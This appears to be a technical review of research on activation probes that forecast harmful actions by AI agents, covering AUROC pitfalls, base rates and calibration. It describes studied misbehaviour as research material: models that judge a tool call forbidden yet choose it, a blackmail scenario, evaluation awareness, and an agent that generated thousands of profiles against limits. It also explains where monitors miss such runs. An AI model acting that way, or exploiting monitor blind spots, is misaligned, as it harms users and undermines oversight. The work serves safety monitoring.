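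An agent may cause harm by mistake, as in the PocketOS deletion, or it may recognize that a rule forbids an action and take it anyway. That choice may depend on an input the agent has not yet received, such as an email containing a secret. Until the input arrives, q averages over the possible inputs. Harmful actions are usually much rarer than failed tasks, so there are few examples for training and testing a probe.

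### Situations, plans and later actions

An agent that finds a customer's password in a log file is in a risky situation whatever it does next. The model may plan to log in with the password and later drop that plan. The probability that the agent will log in depends on the plan, the chance that the plan changes, and what the agent reads in the meantime. This probability can be above zero even if the model has no plan yet.

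A probe that detects only risky situations can appear to predict harmful actions well. Suppose 10% of runs contain a risky situation, and the agent does something harmful in 5% of those runs and in none of the others. A probe that detects the situation perfectly has an AUROC of 0.95, because it ranks every harmful run above the roughly 90% of harmless runs that contain no risky situation. But 95% of the runs it flags are harmless, and among risky runs its ranking is no better than chance. Similarly, a probe that detects only task difficulty can score well at predicting failure when runs from different tasks are pooled.

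A similar remedy is to compare runs in the same situation that end differently. Without this comparison, a claim that a probe reads intentions is hard to interpret. For example, *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) trains a logistic regression on activations from just before a model starts to write, using harmful and benign samples, and describes the result as capturing "latent intent". If the harmful samples mostly begin with harmful requests, the regression could succeed by recognizing the request.

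A model can also identify an action as forbidden and still favour it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated workspace with three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. In the main scenarios, a policy forbade a tool call that the model could make. The researchers presented each scenario either as a question about whether to allow or block the call, or as a choice among several calls. In some cases, the model answered "block" to the question but still gave the forbidden call the highest score.

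A linear probe trained on activations from the question also detected forbidden calls in activations from the choice. On scenario types left out of training, its AUROC at the best layer was 0.76 to 0.88, depending on the model. So the information that the call was forbidden was still present when the model chose.

Chen and colleagues added vectors to the activations to see what influenced the choice. A vector that reliably pushed the model's judgment towards "block" had 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on the choice as a vector derived from the choice itself. A probe for recognized danger may therefore predict the agent's actions poorly. The experiment measured preferences among fixed options, so the gap could differ in an agent that writes its own actions.

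Harm also corresponds to more than one feature. Jiao and Anderson compared pairs of recorded runs with identical messages and final actions. Only the tool description differed, making the action safe in one run and unsafe in the other. Three guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, did no better than chance on these pairs. A direction in the residual stream ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly in the guard models and up to 98% in general-purpose models. This direction was almost perpendicular to the one for openly harmful content, so a probe trained on one kind of harm can easily miss the other.

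These runs were already complete, so the experiment tested detection, not forecasting. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also tested detection, and its probes identified harmful content with F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks. Even detection transfers poorly to new benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson tested their best classifier on benchmarks left out of its training, its average macro-F1, which weights safe and unsafe runs equally, fell from 86.2 to 65.7.

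### Three attempts to read an action in advance

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether activations can warn of harmful text or tool calls before a model generates them. They tried a different method on each of three models, and none produced a robust monitor. The methods failed for different reasons, only some of which were weaknesses in the probe.

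For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the researchers used a direction that perfectly separates a fine-tuned version of the model from its base version (AUROC 1.000). They then applied it to prefills, which are openings of unsafe responses that researchers write for the model to continue. The direction did not cross its alarm threshold in any of the 342 cases where the model continued the unsafe response, or in any of the 143 contexts that the researchers audited just before the model's turn.

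The probe raised no alarms in 342 cases, which shows that it was a poor monitor. A useful one would have flagged some of them, even if the outcome was still uncertain when it read the activations. If the cases are treated as independent, a detection rate above about 0.9% is hard to reconcile with no alarms. The probe's direction was built to distinguish two sets of weights, and that difference need not change when one of the models is about to do something harmful. A lower threshold might have caught some cases, since the number of alarms does not show how the direction ranks safe and unsafe continuations. The result is therefore no evidence that the activations lacked the information needed to predict harm.

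For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers trained probes on activations at the last token of unsafe prefills. The activations identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one domain and applied to another brought no improvement in five of six combinations.

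A probe could achieve a result like this by recognizing only the domain. Suppose there are three equally common domains, and the model continues the unsafe response 58% of the time in one and 8% of the time in the other two. A probe that knows only the domain then has an AUROC of 0.80 and beats the majority guess by 5.3 percentage points. This hypothetical example shows that a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.80 without any information about the model's plans. The poor transfer suggests that the probe learned cues specific to its training domain. Some of the remaining error may come from prefills after which the model could still have continued either way. Measuring how much would require sampling several continuations from each prefill.

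Fomin and colleagues used vectors that represent emotions to study Gemma-3-27B-IT in a scenario where the model can use a tool to commit blackmail. They compared two versions of the scenario that were identical up to a certain input, and found that the activations before that input were indistinguishable.

No probe could have done better here, because identical text gives identical activations, apart from rounding. The comparison shows that the context had not yet determined what would follow.

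The researchers also steered Gemma by adding the emotion vectors to its activations. The effects were less specific to emotions than they first appeared, because vectors for unrelated subjects such as cats, weather and geography weakened the contrast. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence that the emotion normally leads to blackmail, and it does not show that the emotion's natural level predicts blackmail.

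*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) similarly found that directions representing a concept can predict a model's output poorly. The directions were built from contrasting examples of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They predicted whether the model would later emit a particular marker with median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks. The best trained probe reached 0.661. One contrast direction reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have been very misleading.

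### Predicting unsafe answers during reasoning

The results are better when the harmful output follows directly from the model's own reasoning. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found that linear probes could predict, before the model finished reasoning, whether its final response would be aligned. Accuracy depended on how much of the reasoning the probe was given and how far ahead it had to predict. Probes trained only on complete reasoning made these early predictions more accurately than probes trained on partial reasoning.

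*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on potentially malicious prompts. A separate classifier labelled each final response as harmful or harmless. The probes predicted this label from activations on the prompt and the reasoning, but not on the response. Some probes were trained on the model's own reasoning and the labels of its responses. Others were trained on existing conversations placed in a template, so they learned to recognize harmful content rather than to forecast it.

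The table gives AUROCs averaged over the seven models on one test set. Each probe used the last token's activations, the average over all tokens, or the maximum of each learned feature.

| Training data | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a template | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| The model's own reasoning and response labels | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Across all four types of training data, the maximum averaged 0.925 and the last token averaged 0.720. Reading many positions clearly helps, but part of the last token's lower score comes from training. The final token of the template prompts the model to judge the content, whereas the last token of a reasoning text may be any word. Training on the model's own reasoning removes this mismatch and narrows the gap.

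The template probes were not trained on the outcomes they had to forecast, but they scored nearly as well as the probes that were. Recognizing harmful content therefore accounts for most of the score. The study does not compare safe and harmful responses to the same prompt, so a probe can raise its score substantially by identifying dangerous requests.

The reasoning seems to help the probes predict harm. Their predictions improved as they read more of it, and the average score dropped at the start of the reasoning in cases that ended safely. But a model may simply write that it will refuse, in which case the text would be enough. Language models that read the reasoning and predicted the response had an average AUROC of at most 0.82. They were given only the reasoning, while the probes also had the prompt, so this comparison does not isolate the value of activations.

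Cases where the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful are a better test of whether probes detect more than the text shows. With the threshold set so that 5% of safe responses triggered an alarm, the probe caught 38.4% of the 508 such cases. A second classifier, which used the shape of the probe's scores over time, caught 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are well above 5%, but this may be partly because the prompts in these cases were more dangerous than those that led to safe responses. Both methods still missed most of these cases, where a monitor would need more than the written reasoning.

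Some of the weak scores are due to the probe rather than the activations. On Aegis, another safety dataset, the maximum-based probes for the two Gemma-4 models had AUROCs of 0.31 and 0.46, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on Aegis, using how the same probes' scores changed over time, reached 0.93 and 0.91. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also report that in an earlier version of their experiments, 16-bit rounding in the averaging probe brought its scores close to chance.

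Forecasting is harder for agents than for these models, which receive no tool output or messages between their reasoning and their response. Almost everything that determines the outcome for these models is therefore already in the context or still to be generated by the model itself.

### Forecasts from an observer's activations

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) forecasts harm in multi-step agent runs from the activations of a separate observer model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B, which reads the recorded run. At each action, TRACES takes a vector from one of the observer's late layers and measures how closely it matches eight learned patterns. A small recurrent network combines these measurements with the change since the previous action to produce a risk score.

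The researchers measured the AUROC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each run and averaged the four values. On ATBench, which has 1,000 recorded runs, TRACES reached 0.82, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method. On the security part of another benchmark, ASSEBench, the scores were 0.97 and 0.79.

Some of this advantage comes from training on partial runs rather than from using activations. The strongest competitor on ATBench was a language model fine-tuned to label complete runs, while TRACES also trained on partial ones. When the Llama version of TRACES was trained without scoring partial runs, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Measuring at fixed fractions of a run also requires the run's final length, which a live monitor does not have.

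On ATBench, the Llama version flagged 41% of unsafe runs before their last step, and about 76% of its early warnings were correct. It missed a run in which the user told the agent to ignore credit limits and the agent generated 10,000 synthetic profiles, apparently because no single step looked dangerous. It raised a false alarm when an agent looked up a payee while properly verifying an invoice. Errors like these suggest that the score partly tracks cues such as payments and credentials.

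An observer model computes its activations from the transcript, so its success shows that the transcript contains useful information about later harm. That part of the forecast does not require the acting model's own activations. Similarly, Zur and colleagues found that Gemma's activations predicted much of what Llama would answer.

The acting model's activations may still be useful, because the probability of harm depends on which model is acting. Suppose two agents have the same transcript, but one would pay the invoice without permission 2% of the time and the other 20%. An observer model reading that transcript has the same activations in both cases. An observer trained on one agent's outcomes can learn how that agent usually behaves, but its forecasts will be wrong if the operator replaces the agent. The acting model's activations might reveal the difference, although a probe would probably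 need retraining for the new model. They can also contain private reasoning that is missing from the observer's transcript.

Li and colleagues do not train the same kind of probe on the acting model's activations, so they cannot measure what those activations would add. They also could not estimate q by sampling new continuations, because their recorded runs have no working environment.

### When harm is rare

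About half of the runs in ATBench are unsafe, but harm should be far less common in ordinary use. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 turns harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful runs while raising false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 runs, the probe would flag 90 of the 100 harmful runs and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, would be correct.

The false-alarm rate makes most of the difference:

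| Harmless runs flagged | False alarms | Harmful runs caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

A monitor that is right in 8% of its alarms can still be useful if a person or a stronger model checks each one, because they review 1,089 runs instead of 100,000. It would be a bad way to decide which runs to stop automatically. If the 1% false-alarm rate applied to each of 50 steps and the errors were independent, about 39% of harmless runs would trigger at least one alarm.

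AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common harm is. If the scores of harmful and harmless runs follow bell curves of equal width, the probe in this example has an AUROC of about 0.995. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would catch only half of the harmful runs at the same false-alarm rate, and fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. Average precision summarizes the share of alarms that are correct across thresholds. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested single layers, two had almost the same AUROC, 0.948 and 0.952, but their average precision was 0.65 and 0.72.

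Good ranking also does not make a small probability accurate. Suppose a probe is calibrated on data in which half of the runs are harmful, and it gives a run a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 run in 1,000 is harmful in use, the odds have to be divided by 999:

9 / 999 ≈ 0.009.

The correct probability is then about 0.9%, not 90%. Applying this correction to every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. The correction is valid only if the probe's inputs have the same distribution in use as in training, both for harmful runs and for harmless runs. Harmless runs written for a safety benchmark may be very different from ordinary office work.

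Training can distort probabilities too. TRACES defines its score as the probability that the run will end up unsafe, but its loss on partial runs gives early steps of unsafe runs little or no weight, while weighting every step of a safe run equally. If half of the runs with a given context end badly and each unsafe run gets a quarter of the weight of a safe one, this part of the loss is lowest at a score of 0.2 instead of 0.5. For a fixed weight, this distortion doesn't change the ranking. Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they moved their probe from judgments to choices. The probe still ranked the cases well, but its threshold was no longer suitable, and a simple recalibration recovered much of the lost accuracy.

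Recalibrating a probe for rare harm requires many harmful examples. If 1 in 1,000 runs is harmful, an evaluator who logs 10,000 runs can expect about ten harmful ones. If the probe catches nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. It would be even harder to check whether runs scored 0.001 are harmful 0.1% of the time rather than 0.3%.

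The committor test, which samples continuations from points with the same score, also needs much more compute. Estimating a probability of 0.001 with a standard error of half its value takes about 4,000 continuations from a single point, or 200,000 for 50 points. With only 20 continuations per point, none will be harmful 98% of the time when q = 0.001 and 82% of the time when q = 0.01, so the test can hardly distinguish the two.

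A random sample may miss the most dangerous points. Suppose a probe gives many points a score of 0.001, and q is 0 at 99% of them and 0.1 at the remaining 1%. The score is calibrated but far from sufficient. A random sample of 50 of these points has a 39% chance of including at least one dangerous point. If the evaluator then sampled 20 continuations from each point, the overall chance of seeing any harm would be about 36%.

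An evaluator can collect more examples of harmful outcomes by choosing risky situations, such as runs in which the agent has found a password, and can then adjust the results for how often these situations arise. This makes it feasible to test whether the probe distinguishes agents that will misuse the password from those that will not. The test cannot show that the probe's score is sufficient in situations the evaluator did not think to include.
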